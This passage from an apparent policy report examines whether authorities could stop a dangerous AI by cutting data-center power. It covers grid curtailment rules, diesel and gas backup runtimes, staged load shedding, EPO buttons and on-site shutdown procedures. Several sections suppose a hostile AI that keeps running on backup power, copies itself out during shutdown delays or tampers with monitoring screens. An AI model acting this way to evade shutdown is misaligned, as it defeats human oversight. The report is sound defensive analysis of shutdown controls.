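| Texas voluntary program | An expected grid emergency | At least 24 hours' notice | Backup generators, or the grid at a lower level |
| Texas order to run backup or curtail | A grid emergency, after market services run out | Reasonable notice | Backup generators |
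| Texas firm load shed | Too little electricity for all customers | None once the breaker opens | Batteries, generators or an on-site plant |
| Condition on Crusoe Load Two | A transmission emergency | 30 minutes | Any on-site source other than the wind farm |
| PJM's proposed flexible services | A strained grid | 5 minutes | The power plant next door, plus any firm grid service |

Grid operators have no reason to object when a data center switches to its own generators, because switching a 300 MW site frees the same 300 MW for the grid as turning off every server would. Governments sometimes encourage the switch. For October 13–16, 2026, the US Department of Energy authorized PJM to direct backup generators to run as a last resort before the highest level of grid emergency. The department estimated that the country had more than 35 GW of unused backup generation.

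Ireland, where data centers use about a fifth of the country's electricity, took a similar approach. In November 2021, its energy regulator told the grid companies to consider whether a new data center applying to connect could reduce its consumption on request and whether it would bring enough controllable generation to cover its own demand. A data center that meets both conditions puts less strain on the grid during a shortage but is much harder to shut down by cutting its grid supply.

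Suppose the 300 MW campus in the hypothetical case is in Texas, was connected to the grid in 2026, and has a gas plant that can supply 200 MW. During firm load shed, the utility opens the breaker and disconnects the campus from the grid, but the gas plant keeps two-thirds of the campus running. At 12 kW per copy, 200 MW is enough for more than 16,000 copies of the smaller model discussed earlier. If diesel generators cover the other 100 MW, the campus loses no computing until their fuel runs out.

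The developer's eleven leased sites would also be too small for most of these rules. Each draws 15 MW, well below the 75 MW and 50 MW thresholds. In 2025 the Texas commission's staff suggested seeking comments from projects above 25 MW, partly because some analysts feared that developers would build just below 75 MW. Even a 25 MW threshold would exclude the leased sites. A local utility could still physically disconnect them, but it might need a different legal basis, and the circuit supplying a site might also supply its neighbors.

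### Adapting the powers

The best argument for basing an AI shutdown power on these measures is that much of the necessary equipment and staffing will exist anyway. New large data centers in Texas must have curtailment equipment in place when they connect, and FERC expects utilities elsewhere to require remote disconnection. Utility control rooms are staffed overnight, which may not be true of the company leasing the servers. Meters would also show within minutes whether the site had stopped drawing power from the grid. Losing grid power would at least limit how long a data center with modest backup could keep running.

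Legislators would have to change what triggers a cutoff. A utility cannot judge whether an AI system is out of control, so another authority would have to decide and send the utility an order it could verify. The order would also have to cover on-site power. Texas lets the customer choose between running its generators and curtailing load, but a shutdown order for AI would have to forbid running the generators and require someone at the site to keep them off. The utility could not enforce that part from its control room if the operator refused.

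The equipment requirement in Senate Bill 6 also leaves out data centers that connected before 2026. Extending the requirement to them would cost money and probably meet resistance, since their owners built them under different rules. Unless it is extended, an old data center full of new AI chips could remain exempt.

Disconnection could also harm people who have nothing to do with the AI system. During the Texas rulemaking, the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that the state could disconnect sites hosting services for health care, emergency responders and banks. The exemption for critical customers may not protect these sites. An industrial customer qualifies if losing power would create a dangerous or life-threatening condition at its own site, but when a data center that holds hospital records loses power, the danger arises at the hospital.

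Cutting the supply could also destabilize the grid. Supply and demand have to match at every moment, so when a very large load disappears, power plants have to reduce their output quickly to keep the frequency from rising too far. Shedding load helps restore the balance during a shortage, but an AI emergency could come on a mild night with plenty of electricity, when suddenly losing several gigawatt campuses might cause a disturbance. Grid operators would probably want to reduce the load in steps, for instance by spreading a 1,000 MW cut over five minutes at 200 MW per minute. That delay is reasonable for most purposes, but it would give a hostile system time to move its work elsewhere.

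A broader trigger would create new opportunities for error and abuse. Under the present rules, anyone can check a claimed shortage against the grid's reserves and frequency. Outsiders have no comparable way to check a claim that an AI system has escaped control, and the first evidence may be ambiguous or secret. An official could order a shutdown by mistake or for political reasons, and an intruder might forge an order to black out a competitor or a bank. Requiring a second authority to confirm the order would reduce these risks but delay the shutdown somewhat.

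Developers might also respond by avoiding the grid, since a utility cannot cut power to a site that is fully disconnected from it. The June FERC order already allows a generator serving a data center to leave PJM's system and supply the site as an island. Many developers are building their own power plants because they cannot get a grid connection soon enough, and the prospect of a government shutdown order would give them another reason to do so.

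## Batteries, generators and on-site power plants

A data center's backup equipment, fuel supply and access to more fuel determine how long it can run after a utility disconnects it from the grid. Some AI halls would lose power almost immediately, a typical building with diesel backup might run for a day or two, and a campus with its own gas plant could run indefinitely.

### The first minute and the first days

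A site with batteries and diesel generators typically goes through these stages:

1. *Milliseconds:* The UPS detects the fall in grid voltage and switches the servers to batteries. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at AWS, writes that the electronic switch operates in a fraction of a cycle. On the US grid, one cycle lasts about 17 milliseconds.
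2. *Seconds:* The control system tells the generators to start. A large diesel engine usually needs about 10 seconds to reach full speed, and generators that share a load need a little longer to synchronize with one another.
3. *About a minute:* The generators carry the servers, restart the cooling equipment and recharge the batteries.
4. *Hours:* The generators draw down their fuel tanks.
5. *Days:* Trucks refill the tanks, or the site goes dark.

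The batteries normally last only a few minutes at full load, so the building will soon lose power if the generators fail to start. Operators install spare generators to make this unlikely.

Each generator is about the size of a locomotive. Generators are typically rated at 2 to 3 MW, and together they can power a data center's operations through an outage, according to Barnes (2025) in *Intro to Data Centers and Air Quality*. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers, has more than 4,000 of these generators, according to Bisnow's *Why Using Diesel Generators At Virginia Data Centers Poses 'A Real Risk'*.

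Fuel storage varies more than starting time. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, sets a 12-hour minimum for fuel stored on site, and many owners keep enough for one or two days. Owners can also refill the tanks while the generators run. In the summer of 2025, a substation fire forced data centers in Loudoun County onto their diesel generators, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center’s Polluting Generators*. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, which campaigns against data center sprawl, compared the noise to planes landing constantly for more than 24 hours.

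When grid power returns, whether a site reconnects automatically depends on its equipment. Most UPS systems use batteries, either in large units of 2 to 5 MW or in small ones of 3 to 4 kW inside the racks. Both kinds typically reconnect automatically once the voltage is normal. Other sites use a heavy spinning flywheel, which supplies power until a clutch connects it to a diesel engine. Staff typically have to reconnect these sites by hand, according to NERC's *Incident Review*, a study of a mass disconnection in Virginia.

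### Mass disconnections in Virginia

Colgan and colleagues cite two events in which data centers kept running on backup power. Northern Virginia has had three such events since 2024, all of which began with a fault on a transmission line.

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230,000-volt line. Automatic controls disconnected the line and tried to reconnect it three times from each end, in case the fault was temporary. The fault was permanent, so the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and lowered the voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

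NERC found that the data centers' own controls, not the utility, had disconnected about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid by moving servers to backup power. Some of these controls count voltage dips. If they detect three within a minute, they typically switch the site to backup power until someone reconnects it manually. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off the grid for hours.

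The loss of demand raised the grid's frequency from its normal 60 hertz to 60.047, and it took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 percent above normal. Operators brought it down by switching off capacitor banks, which support voltage when demand is high. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* describes "drastic action" to avoid widespread blackouts, but NERC found that neither frequency nor voltage had reached a dangerous level.

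On February 17, 2025, a similar event took about 1,500 MW of demand off the grid, according to PJM. Christie's *The Tail Wagging the Dog* reproduces a Wall Street Journal report that about 40 data centers switched to backup power when a high-voltage line malfunctioned. A PJM executive told the newspaper that the event had caused concern but not an emergency, and asked what would happen if 3,000 or 5,000 MW disappeared.

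At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230,000-volt line out of service on the grid run by PJM, and 2,970 MW of data center demand switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, or by almost 4 percent. PJM cut generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, while NERC allows 30. The local utility, Dominion Energy, said the data centers had been on backup power for "a very short period of time," The Energy News Beat reports in *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning*.

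These events are strong evidence that backup systems can take over many buildings at once without anyone planning it. They are weaker evidence about a long shutdown, because operators could reconnect their sites to the grid when they chose, probably before most sites needed more fuel. In an emergency cut, the utility would keep the breaker open, so operators could not reconnect.

Operators have good reason to keep their controls sensitive because, according to Savalia, switching to battery does no harm, while a rack losing power is disastrous. Regulators are now trying to keep data centers connected to the grid during brief faults. Texas introduced such a requirement in August 2026, and PJM expects national standards to include one in 2027. A utility could still disconnect a site on purpose under these rules.

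### A 15 MW site on diesel

For one of the hypothetical developer's leased sites, the fuel calculation is simple. A liter of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a large generator turns somewhat less than 40 percent of it into electricity. If we take 3.75 kilowatt-hours of electricity per liter, a 15 MW site uses

$$\frac{15{,}000\ \text{kW}}{3.75\ \text{kWh per liter}} = 4{,}000\ \text{liters per hour}$$

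The site would burn a little over 1,000 gallons of fuel an hour. Six generators of 2.75 MW each could power it, and a seventh would serve as a backup if one failed. A full road tanker holds around 30,000 liters, enough for seven and a half hours, so the site would need a little over three deliveries a day. All eleven leased sites would need about 35 a day.

A site can make its fuel last much longer by running fewer servers. The table shows how long a full tank would last without deliveries if fuel use fell in proportion to the load. That assumption is somewhat optimistic because generators become less efficient when lightly loaded.

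| Fuel on site | At full load | At half load | At one-tenth load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 liters | 12 hours | 1 day | 5 days |
| 96,000 liters | 1 day | 2 days | 10 days |
| 192,000 liters | 2 days | 4 days | 20 days |

One-tenth of the site's load is 1.5 MW, still enough to run 125 copies of the smaller model discussed earlier, at 12 kW each. To protect customers' data during an outage, an operator might switch off most servers and keep a few essential ones on. If the dangerous system is running on those servers, this will extend its running time from hours to days.

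The authorities could also intervene by stopping deliveries of diesel, which the building's owner would normally order and people would have to drive to the site. If the owner cooperates, stopping the generators would be faster than waiting for the tanks to empty. Waiting is useful mainly when the owner is unreachable or refuses to act, and then someone would need the legal right to stop the deliveries.

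### Sites with their own power plants

An on-site power plant, unlike a standby generator, is meant to run every day. Most burn natural gas in turbines or engines. According to the Joyce Foundation's *Data Centers Bi-Weekly Update* (2026), fuel cells, which generate electricity from a fuel without burning it, are also becoming more common because developers can install them quickly.

These plants can be very large, as at the Goodnight site in Texas. *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) describes a 2.67 GW campus in West Texas that Joulent is developing with Chevron. Microsoft requires it to have power 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes without power a year. To meet this standard, the developers have added engineering time and delayed first power delivery from 2027 to 2028.

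Some sites have both a power plant and standby generators. Vantage applied for forty diesel generators of 2,750 kW each at its VA2 data center in Loudoun County, according to Virginia DEQ (2026), the state's environmental regulator. Together they could supply 110 MW. According to a statement in Northern Virginia Magazine, gas turbines power the site and the diesel generators run in emergencies. Losing the gas supply at such a site would not necessarily stop the servers.

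Suppose the hypothetical developer's gas plant can power the entire 300 MW campus. If its turbines turn 35 percent of the gas's energy into electricity, they need about 857 MW of heat. A cubic meter of natural gas provides roughly 10 kilowatt-hours, so the plant burns about 86,000 cubic meters an hour. The gas arrives by pipeline, so the campus needs no fuel trucks. On diesel, it would use 80,000 liters an hour and need 64 tankers a day.

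A grid cut would therefore not limit how long this campus could run. The authorities would have to ask the plant's operator to shut it down or the gas company to stop supplying it. Stopping the gas could affect other customers on the same pipe, and the campus might be able to keep running on diesel generators or stored liquefied gas.

A campus with its own power plant can still have trouble when it loses the grid. If the plant was supplying only part of the load, it may overload unless the site immediately switches off some servers or has batteries to cover the difference. Even a plant large enough for the whole load then has to match its output to demand without help from the grid.

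Matching on-site generation to demand is especially hard during training, when thousands of chips start and pause together. Malik reports a power-equipment executive's estimate that half the demand of a gigawatt site can switch on and off every few seconds. An anonymous source told Malik that turbines at Colossus in Memphis had cracked and that batteries had been added to smooth out the swings. Elsewhere, batteries installed for this purpose have sometimes needed replacing within months or weeks.

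A campus cut off from the grid might have to pause its training runs but keep serving a finished model, which is usually a steadier load. Batteries alone would not power such a campus for long. A large battery storing 1,200 megawatt-hours would supply 300 megawatts for four hours. The Joyce Foundation reports that companies are installing more long-duration storage, which could extend battery power to days.

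### AI halls without full backup

Some companies have decided that their AI chips don't need backup power. A training run, unlike a bank's payment system, can restart from a checkpoint after an outage and repeat the lost work. Backup is also expensive for large sites. Fairwater Atlanta has about 636 MW of IT power, so backing up the computing hardware alone would take more than 230 generators of 2.75 MW each.

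Microsoft said in 2025 that the grid supply at its Atlanta site was reliable enough that it did without on-site generation and UPS systems for the AI chips. It probably has backup power for some other equipment, such as data storage and networks, and it has installed some energy storage to smooth out swings in demand. If the utility disconnected a site built this way, most of the AI chips would probably lose power within seconds.

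Cutting grid power would shut down the computers in halls like these, as people who talk about unplugging an AI expect. This would be most useful for stopping a frontier training run, because no other site may be large enough to continue it. Companies have more reason to buy full backup for halls that serve paying customers, which are more likely to be running a finished model. An emergency planner would need to know how each hall is built, since satellite images may show generators but not which equipment they supply.

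### Dropping many sites at once

If an authority wanted to halt AI computing across a region, the number of sites that utilities could safely cut off at once would depend partly on how fast the grid's frequency rose. The surplus energy speeds up the power plants' spinning generators, and the frequency initially rises at a rate of about

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS}$$

Here *f*₀ is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the lost demand, and *S* is the total capacity of the generators running. *H* is the number of seconds that the energy stored in the generators' spinning parts could supply their full output. Suppose *H* is 4 seconds and a 60-hertz grid loses 3.8 GW of demand. With 500 GW of generators running, the frequency starts to rise by about 0.06 hertz per second. With 60 GW, it starts to rise by almost 0.5 hertz per second, which leaves power plants much less time to respond.

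PJM belongs to a very large grid that covers most of eastern North America, which helps explain why it could absorb the loss in July 2026. Texas has its own, much smaller grid, so a cut that PJM could handle might be dangerous there. The danger also depends on how much generation operators can reduce. Savalia points out that plants already running at minimum output, as might happen on a mild night, cannot go lower.

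High voltage is a more local problem. In July 2026 it caused a second group of data centers to disconnect after they had stayed connected through the original fault. A deliberate cut could also cause data centers that were not its targets to disconnect. Most of them would keep running on generators, but the grid would lose their demand too, and a hospital's records might depend on a diesel generator.

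Past events suggest that utilities could cut off a few very large sites at once. Four of the five largest sites in Epoch AI's database are on the eastern grid, with about 3.6 GW of IT power between them. Cooling would make their total demand somewhat higher, but at least one, Colossus, gets some of its power from its own turbines. The four sites are in different states, and the eastern grid has already handled a loss of about this size in a single area without warning.

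Grid operators have no comparable experience of disconnecting dozens of campuses, so they would probably reduce generation before each stage of the cut. To remove 12 GW of load from the eastern grid, for example, they might cut 3 GW at a time and wait ten minutes between cuts, slightly longer than PJM needed to recover in July 2026. The last sites would then lose grid power half an hour after the first. The waits might have to be longer if power plants could not reduce their output quickly enough. Still, half an hour is short compared with the day or two that a site with diesel generators can run after losing grid power.

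NERC warns that large blocks of demand can also upset the balance between supply and demand if they return in an uncontrolled way. Utilities would want to agree with the data centers on the order and pace of reconnection before closing any breakers.

### A weak backstop that starts a clock

Colgan and colleagues call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop." The best reply is that a grid cut removes some capacity immediately and limits how long much of the rest can run. To see how much a cut would achieve in the hypothetical case, suppose an on-site gas plant can supply only 200 of the campus's 300 MW, the campus has no diesel generators, and each leased site has 12 hours of fuel. At noon, utilities disconnect all twelve sites, and nobody delivers diesel.

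| Time | Campus | Leased sites | Total | Share of original capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before noon | 300 MW | 165 MW | 465 MW | 100% |
| Just after noon | 200 MW | 165 MW | 365 MW | 78% |
| After midnight | 200 MW | 0 MW | 200 MW | 43% |

The cut would remove more than half of the developer's capacity within a day, without help from site operators. This would slow an attack but not stop it, because the remaining 200 MW could still run thousands of copies of the model, and the gas plant could keep running with no fixed time limit.

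Backup power could also give an AI system time to copy itself elsewhere. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) raises this possibility for a slow legal process, and the same concern applies while backup fuel runs down. At 11 minutes per copy, as in the earlier example, 12 hours on diesel is enough to send out about 65 copies of the 405-gigabyte model. Unless someone isolates the site from the network first, cutting grid power could leave the system running and online for hours.

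Colgan and colleagues are therefore right about a grid cut used alone against a site with its own power. Their description is too pessimistic for training halls without backup, which a utility could stop in seconds. At other sites, a grid cut is more useful as part of a shutdown that also turns off the site's own power sources. The owner's staff or the fire service can reach the switches for those sources, which are inside the fence and beyond the utility's reach.

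## Shutting off power inside the building

Many server rooms have a red button near the exit that triggers an emergency power off (EPO) system. The system disconnects the equipment in a room or zone from its power supply, including the UPS, which a utility cannot disconnect. According to TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?*, its purpose is to limit damage and protect rescuers in emergencies such as fires, floods and electrocutions. Engineers did not design EPO systems to stop software, and many large data centers do not have them.

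### What the button disconnects

EC&M's *Protecting Information Technology Equipment and the NEC* (2012) describes a common arrangement:

1. Someone presses a button at one of the room's main exits.
2. The button sends a signal to a contactor (a heavy, electrically operated switch) or to breakers with a "shunt trip," a coil that makes them open.
3. The electronic equipment in the room loses power almost immediately.
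4. The same button, or one beside it, stops the room's air handling and closes dampers in the ducts so that smoke doesn't spread.

The button has to cut the output of the UPS because the UPS may be in another room. EC&M explains that a UPS there would keep powering the servers after someone shut off the mains, and that firefighters with hoses could touch live equipment. The 2008 edition of the US electrical code, which Solar365 reproduces, also required the control to disconnect the UPS battery from its load.

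Some servers have their own batteries. IBM's *Unit emergency power off* describes a server with a built-in power-off switch. If an electrician connects the room's EPO system to that switch, pressing the room button also disconnects the server's internal battery. Without such a connection, a server or rack with its own battery could keep running for several minutes.

In a large room, the operator can divide the equipment into zones, each with its own control, so that a fire at one end doesn't require cutting power at the other. The table compares an EPO control with three actions people sometimes confuse with it.

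| Action | Immediate effect | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the building's main breaker | Cuts the grid supply | The servers, on batteries and then generators |
| Setting off the fire alarm | Warns people and usually alerts the fire service | The servers, unless the alarm also triggers a power cut |
| Orderly server shutdown | Saves data, ends programs and turns the servers off | Cooling, batteries and the servers' management controllers |
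| Pressing an EPO button | Cuts power to the equipment in one room or zone | Lights, other zones and equipment with its own battery |

A data center's fire alarm and power shutoff can be separate controls. In the University of Illinois data center, pulling the fire alarm alerts the campus safety office and the fire department, while red buttons cut the power (University of Illinois, 2025).

Unlike an orderly shutdown, an EPO control gives programs no time to save their work. Under its outage plan, Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, calls in a database expert as soon as possible so that the databases can be closed before they are corrupted. The plan mentions the EPO control only as a possible way to save equipment from overheating. In an AI emergency, an abrupt cut would also erase the servers' working memory, which investigators might want to examine. The model's weights would normally survive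 on disk, so someone could load them again later.

An EPO control can keep equipment off longer than many remote commands can. A breaker opened by a shunt trip stays open until someone resets it, so the servers won't restart when grid power returns. But anyone with access to the breaker can reset it in a moment, so someone has to lock it open to keep the power off.

### When the code requires one

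The National Electrical Code (NEC) is a model code that the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) revises every three years. The current edition, from 2026, has legal force only where a state or local government adopts it. In Minnesota, for example, a committee was reviewing the changes in September 2025, according to the Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *NEC 2026 Adoption Review Committee* (2025).

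Article 645 of the NEC covers rooms for information technology equipment. It offers designers more flexible wiring rules in exchange for meeting six conditions, which NFPA (2024) sets out in its draft of the 2026 edition:

- The room has a means of disconnecting the power and cooling.
- Its ventilation is separate from the rest of the building, or has dampers that close in an emergency.
- A testing organization has listed the equipment as meeting safety standards.
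- Only people who operate or maintain the equipment have access.
- Fire-resistant walls, floors and ceilings separate the room from other spaces.
- The room contains only electrical equipment and wiring associated with its operation.

A designer who follows the ordinary wiring rules does not need this exchange and can leave out the EPO button. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You* made this point about the 2005 edition. According to jar546's *Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645*, the 2026 edition moves the six conditions to another paragraph but keeps the choice. The writer, a building official, admits to wrongly enforcing the button requirement for years. Some designers argued, but none pointed out that their wiring made the button optional. Some EPO buttons may therefore exist only because officials and designers misread the code.

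The code also exempts critical operations data systems from having remote disconnect controls if the operator has smoke detection, fire suppression, suitable cables under any raised floor and an approved procedure for removing power. Qualified staff must also be continuously available to tell emergency responders how to disconnect the equipment. According to EC&M, this exemption applies only to facilities covered by the code's separate rules for critical power systems, so an ordinary commercial data center may not qualify.

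For an emergency planner, the critical-systems exemption is better than the ordinary-wiring route because it lets the owner omit the button only if people who know what to do are available. A designer who uses ordinary wiring avoids Article 645 altogether. The building still has breakers, but the article does not require its owner to keep anyone available who knows how to use them.

Local rules can override the designer's preference. Total Uptime's *EPO* warns that a data center cannot open without the approval of local officials, even if its owner is right about the code. A workplace safety rule in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *California Code of Regulations* (2024) requires a means of disconnecting all electronic equipment in an information technology room, subject to an exception. Using ordinary wiring may therefore not avoid the requirement in California.

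A room must meet NFPA 75, a standard for protecting information technology equipment from fire, before its designer can use Article 645's flexible wiring rules. The latest edition is from 2024, and NFPA (2026) has been collecting proposals for the next one. On its own, NFPA 75 binds an owner only where a government or contract requires it, and Consulting-Specifying Engineer reported that most jurisdictions had not adopted it. The standard also allows alternative designs that give equivalent protection. According to NFPA (2023), the revisions for the 2024 edition include the owner, insurers and emergency services in the process for such designs, and the local authority makes the final decision.

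Great Britain's Electricity at Work Regulations 1989 are more general. They require suitable means of cutting off and isolating electrical equipment where necessary to prevent danger. Whether a server room needs an EPO button depends on the danger in that room, because the regulations don't offer designers alternative wiring rules in exchange for installing one.

### Accidental shutdowns

An EPO button can cut power despite the batteries and generators that operators spend heavily on. Data Center Knowledge's *Averting Disaster With the EPO Button* reports figures from two UPS vendors. One counted 20 EPO incidents between January 2002 and June 2003, or 13 percent of all UPS failures. The other attributed 26 percent of failures caused by human error to EPO controls. These figures explain why operators came to distrust the buttons, but they are more than twenty years old and do not show how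 often a typical button causes an outage.

People commonly trigger an emergency power off (EPO) by mistaking its button for a door release. Data Center Knowledge describes a delivery person at a financial institution with $3 trillion under management who pressed the wrong one of two buttons beside a door. The button can also be bumped by accident. In *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)*, Huff remembers a school visit to an insurance company's data center in the 1990s, when an operator standing between the children and the mainframe to protect it leaned back and hit its EPO button.

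In the best-documented recent case, the control center for New York City's subway lost power on August 29, 2021. The outage affected more than 80 trains and disrupted service for several hours. *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)* (Donelan, 2021) quotes the official findings that someone had most likely pressed the EPO button and that the button had no protective cover. The investigators recommended keeping the electrical equipment's communication systems active so that staff could monitor it.

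People also press the button on purpose. On a Sunday in 2007, at about 9 p.m., an annoyed technician pressed the EPO button in a data center that controlled California's electricity grid, according to Total Uptime. Staff fixed the problem fairly quickly. A cover that prevents accidental presses would do little to stop an employee from pressing the button deliberately.

Organizations that keep EPO buttons try to limit their use. UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* tells people to contact staff first if they can and to use the covered buttons only when safety is at risk. Under a policy like this, an employee who got a phone call about a dangerous AI system might reasonably refuse to press the button. To prevent that, the company would have to add such emergencies to its procedures in advance and give employees a way to verify the caller.

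### A campus without a single switch

A large campus can have many EPO zones and no control that covers them all. Firefighters need to make the area around a fire safe, which rarely requires shutting down every building. The electrical code also treats buildings separately. For example, EC&M's *TIA Proposed for 2026 NEC Regarding Disconnecting Means* (2026) covers a proposed amendment on where to put the disconnecting means for each building or structure.

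Suppose the 300 MW campus in the hypothetical case has six buildings of 50 MW, and each EPO zone covers 2.5 MW, for a total of 120 zones. If a person needs two minutes to reach and operate each control, one person would take four hours to shut down the campus. Six people, one in each building, would take 40 minutes. Electricians could probably work faster at the larger breakers that feed whole buildings, but they would also have to keep the generators and batteries from supplying power.

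An engineer could link all the zones to one button, but the owner would have good reason to object. If each of the 120 controls caused an accidental shutdown once in 50 years, the campus would have 2.4 accidents a year and lose 2.5 MW each time. With one button equally prone to accidents, it would lose all 300 MW once in 50 years. Either way, the average loss would be 6 MW a year. But software can usually move work away from a failed zone, while the sudden loss of a campus would interrupt many customers and disturb the grid. A remote version of the button would also be an attractive target for an intruder.

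### An authorized shutdown on site

If no single button cuts all the power, the people on site have to shut down each source separately. They need someone with the authority to accept the order and a qualified electrician who knows the building. A second person should check the electrician's work, and staff who understand the generators and cooling should be present or on the phone. If there is time for an orderly shutdown, the people who run the servers also take part. In an outage, Fermilab calls in an electrician and specialists in databases, hardware and networks.

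The generators start when the grid supply fails, so staff first prevent them from starting. Staff then disconnect the grid and any on-site power plant, and finally shut off the UPS and its batteries. They lock each breaker open as they go.

To confirm that everything is off, the electrician checks a meter on a source known to be live, then uses it to test the circuits. An open breaker is not enough proof, because another source may still feed the same equipment. The building's monitoring screens are also weak evidence if the AI system might have gained access to them, but a handheld meter and a visit to each generator do not depend on that software.

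Firefighters may need help finding all these sources. The 2026 code requires a plaque beside a building's main disconnect showing where to disconnect the building's other energy sources, according to Electrical Contractor's *Modernizing the Code's Structure*. *Response Considerations for Data Centers*, by Neal, Gregg and Collins, recommends that fire crews become familiar with these facilities because an accidental shutdown could have nationwide effects.

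Cutting power to equipment during a fire can take a while. In a 2025 case reported by CRN's *Authorities*, a crew used extinguishers to control a fire in a live electrical cabinet while waiting for someone to cut the power. In an older fire at a telephone facility, removing all the power took more than two hours and several attempts because the building had redundant power sources and no simple emergency shutdown.

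Some hazards remain after the power is off. A disconnected battery still holds its charge, and the capacitors in a UPS can stay dangerous for several minutes. Generator exhausts and liquid cooling pipes may be hot enough to cause burns. A damaged lithium-ion battery can go into thermal runaway, a chain reaction that cannot be stopped once it starts, according to FacilitiesNet's *Data Center Reliability*. ASIS International's *Challenges to Incident Response at Secured Data Centers* adds that some operators spread these batteries throughout the building rather than keeping them in one room.

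Fire officials can also keep a site shut down. After an accident at a company called The Planet, the fire department evacuated the building and barred staff from using the backup generators, according to lecture slides from the University of Illinois. About 9,000 undamaged servers went down. A fire department can therefore block the use of on-site power that a utility cannot control, although officials gave this order because of a fire hazard.

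At a lightly staffed site, most of the shutdown time may be spent waiting for the right people to arrive. At night, a leased 15 MW site might have a security guard and no electrician. If the electrician lives 90 minutes away and needs 30 minutes to shut off the power sources, the shutdown takes two hours. If the site has EPO controls, the guard could instead verify the order by phone and start pressing buttons within ten minutes. The best argument for EPO controls at small sites is that a guard can use them without electrical training.

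The hypothetical developer has eleven such sites. If each has an independent 80 percent chance of having a qualified electrician present, the chance that all eleven do is 0.8^11, or about 9 percent. On most nights, at least one site would have to wait for an electrician to travel there. An emergency plan should list who is on duty at each site and how long their replacements take to arrive.

### A hospital in the next cage

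Emergency power off (EPO) controls are least suitable when two tenants share a room and only one of them has to stop. For example, a dangerous model might run in ten racks of 120 kW each in a 3 MW colocation hall, while a hospital keeps its patient records system in the next cage. If one EPO zone covers the whole hall, pressing the button would stop both systems and their cooling.

Not every hall has such a button. One contributor to *Purdue's insurer REQUIRES fire sprinklers in data*, a mailing-list discussion, described being in a fairly large multi-tenant data center with no visible EPO buttons, and thought the damage from pressing one would be horrendous. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the incentives of a company with many tenants, where one tenant's emergency could harm the others.

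The building's owner can cut power more precisely by opening only the breakers that supply the AI tenant's racks. In a typical hall, each rack has two feeds from separate UPS systems and can run on either one. Ten racks therefore have 20 breakers, and opening half of them may not shut down any of the racks. If a pair of technicians takes a minute to check and open each breaker, the job takes 20 minutes. If they miss one rack, it will still have enough power to run a copy of the larger model discussed earlier.

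Incorrect labels are the main danger to the hospital. The technicians can reduce this danger by opening the breakers on one feed to every AI rack before touching the other feed. If one of those breakers actually supplies a hospital rack, the hospital's servers should keep running on their other feed. The meters would show the mistake, because the load on the hospital's remaining feed would rise. The technicians could then restore the first feed and trace the cables before continuing. This method protects the hospital only if both of its feeds are working at the start.

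Staff can first disconnect the AI tenant's network connections to keep the model from acting on the outside world during those 20 minutes, while its servers stay on. The contract may limit the owner's right to do this. If the isolation works, the extra time causes little harm, and the owner has no good reason to press an EPO button that would also cut off the hospital.

During a fire, fire departments usually want to power down as large an area as possible for their crews' safety, according to Data Center Knowledge. But staff at a Terremark data center isolated the room where equipment had failed and worked with firefighters to put out a small fire. Customers with equipment upstairs noticed nothing, though equipment on different floors is much easier to separate than two cages that share a hall.

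The choice is harder if the owner cannot isolate the AI tenant, or if both tenants depend on the same breaker. Someone then has to compare the harm the model could do if the shutdown is delayed with the harm of taking the hospital's records offline. The decision is much easier if the hospital can switch to another site and has practiced doing so. If the switch takes ten minutes, the owner might warn the hospital and wait, unless the model is likely to do more harm in that time than the outage would.

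## What fires, cooling failures and other sudden site losses show

Fires, cooling failures and attacks have taken data centers offline with little or no warning. The unplugging argument assumes that someone can stop the hardware quickly and that the work does not resume elsewhere, and these losses are the closest thing to an experiment on both assumptions. The most informative cases are abrupt losses with a record of when they happened and which services they affected, and with a published inquiry, preferably by someone other than the operator.

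Few cases meet all of these conditions. ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* describes the Energy Incident Register, a public list that at one count included 93 data center incidents from 2010 to 2026. Of these, 52 were fires or other heat-related events. In 53 of the 93, published accounts did not identify the equipment that failed. The table gives the main figures for six better-documented losses.

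| Site and date | Cause | From first sign to power off | What cut the power | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVHcloud, Strasbourg, March 2021 | Fire in battery and UPS rooms | 2 h 53 min | Staff, the utility, then empty batteries | One building destroyed |
| Google, London, July 2022 | Cooling failure in a heatwave | 3 h 32 min | Google's engineers | 18 h 23 min; last machines 35 h 15 min |
| SK C&C, Pangyo, October 2022 | Battery fire | Same day | Fire department | Kakao: 127 h 33 min |
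| South Korean government, Daejeon, September 2025 | Battery fire | By the next day | Fire damage and its side effects | Half of the systems after 21 days |
| AWS, United Arab Emirates, March 2026 | Drone strikes | Same day | Strike damage and the fire department | One zone beyond recovery |
| Google, Netherlands, July 2026 | Voltage dip that stopped the cooling | 3 h 31 min | Automatic protection and Google's engineers | 14 h 55 min of disruption |

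In the three cases with exact times, the power went off about three hours after the first sign of trouble. Opening a breaker takes a fraction of a second, so it accounts for almost none of that delay.

### Cutting the power during a fire

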